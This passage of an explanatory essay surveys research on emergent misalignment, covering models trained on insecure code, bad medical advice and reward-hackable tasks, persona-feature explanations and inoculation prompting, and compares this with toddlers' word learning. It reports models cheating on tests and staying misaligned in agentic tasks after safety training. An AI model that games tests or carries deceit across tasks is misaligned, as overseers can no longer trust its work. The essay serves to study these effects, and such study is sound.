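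The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training, rewarding it for good answers in conversations with users. Afterwards it behaved well in similar conversations but remained misaligned in some tasks where it worked as an agent. The correction stayed largely within conversation, even though the bad behaviour had spread from programming to other settings.

This evidence is more worrying than the study of insecure code because the experiment used real training tasks and rewarded the model for passing tests, not for causing harm. However, the researchers deliberately chose tasks with loopholes and told the model about ways to exploit them. The experiment shows that cheating can spread to other behaviour under these conditions, but it doesn't measure how often this would happen in normal development.

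### Why narrow training might have broad effects

One simple explanation for the misalignment of models trained on insecure code is that this further training wears away their earlier safety training. This does not fit well with a comparison that Betley and colleagues made with jailbroken models, which they had trained to comply with harmful requests. The models trained on insecure code were much more likely than the jailbroken models to refuse such requests, yet gave more misaligned answers to harmless questions.

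Another explanation is that a model could fit the insecure code by becoming more like the kind of character who would write it. Language models first train on text that includes the words of many kinds of people and fictional characters, and someone who secretly sabotages a program is probably also hostile in other ways. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, supports this explanation. It identified a pattern of internal activity that was strongest in text from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made a model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment. A few hundred harmless training examples were enough to restore good behaviour.

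The broad change may also be easier for training to find than the narrow one. Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice. To produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to penalize changes in its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, training led to the general change, which fitted the examples just as well with a smaller adjustment to the parameters. This resembles Scimeca's result with image classifiers, where many more parameter settings classified by colour than by shape.

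These two explanations are compatible, since a character that the model can already imitate would also be an easy solution to reach. Evidence from reward hacking fits both. In a form of inoculation prompting, MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. Misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model still cheated almost every time it could. As in blocking, the instruction may have accounted for the cheating and so reduced how much training changed the model's general character.

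A more cautious account is that misaligned behaviour depends on how closely a new situation resembles training. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when they had to answer in a code-like format. This result and the tag experiment suggest that context limits the "broad trait". That name may also overstate the evidence, as "prefers colour" did for maze agents that followed a single colour channel.

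### How far the comparison with word learning holds

In both cases, what the learner has already learned affects how broadly it generalises from a few examples. Toddlers draw on the nouns they know. If the explanation in terms of characters is right, language models carry deceptive behaviour from one subject to others because deception spans subjects in the text they learned from.

The comparison is also weaker because of what the models trained on insecure code learned. They spread one kind of behaviour to new situations, which does not require a second-order generalization like the toddlers' rule about names. In this respect they are closer to the maze agents that went on valuing crosses. To test whether a model can learn such a rule, researchers could train it on several unrelated habits, each confined to one subject, and then see whether the next habit it learns stays within its subject.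 If it did, the model would have learned something about how far to extend what it is taught.

GPT-4o was less consistent than the children. Trained toddlers usually chose the right shape for a familiar name, while GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only about a fifth of the time, even on selected questions. Misaligned answers at that rate can do harm, but they are weak evidence that the model has adopted a goal.

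Designers would often want a model to treat behaviour as a sign of general character. They cannot give examples of honesty on every subject, so they rely on a model that learns honesty on some subjects to be honest on others. This preference fails when a narrow set of examples rewards deceit or cheating, because the model then generalises the bad behaviour just as widely. The safety training in MacDiarmid's study suggests that designers cannot count on good behaviour to generalise equally well.
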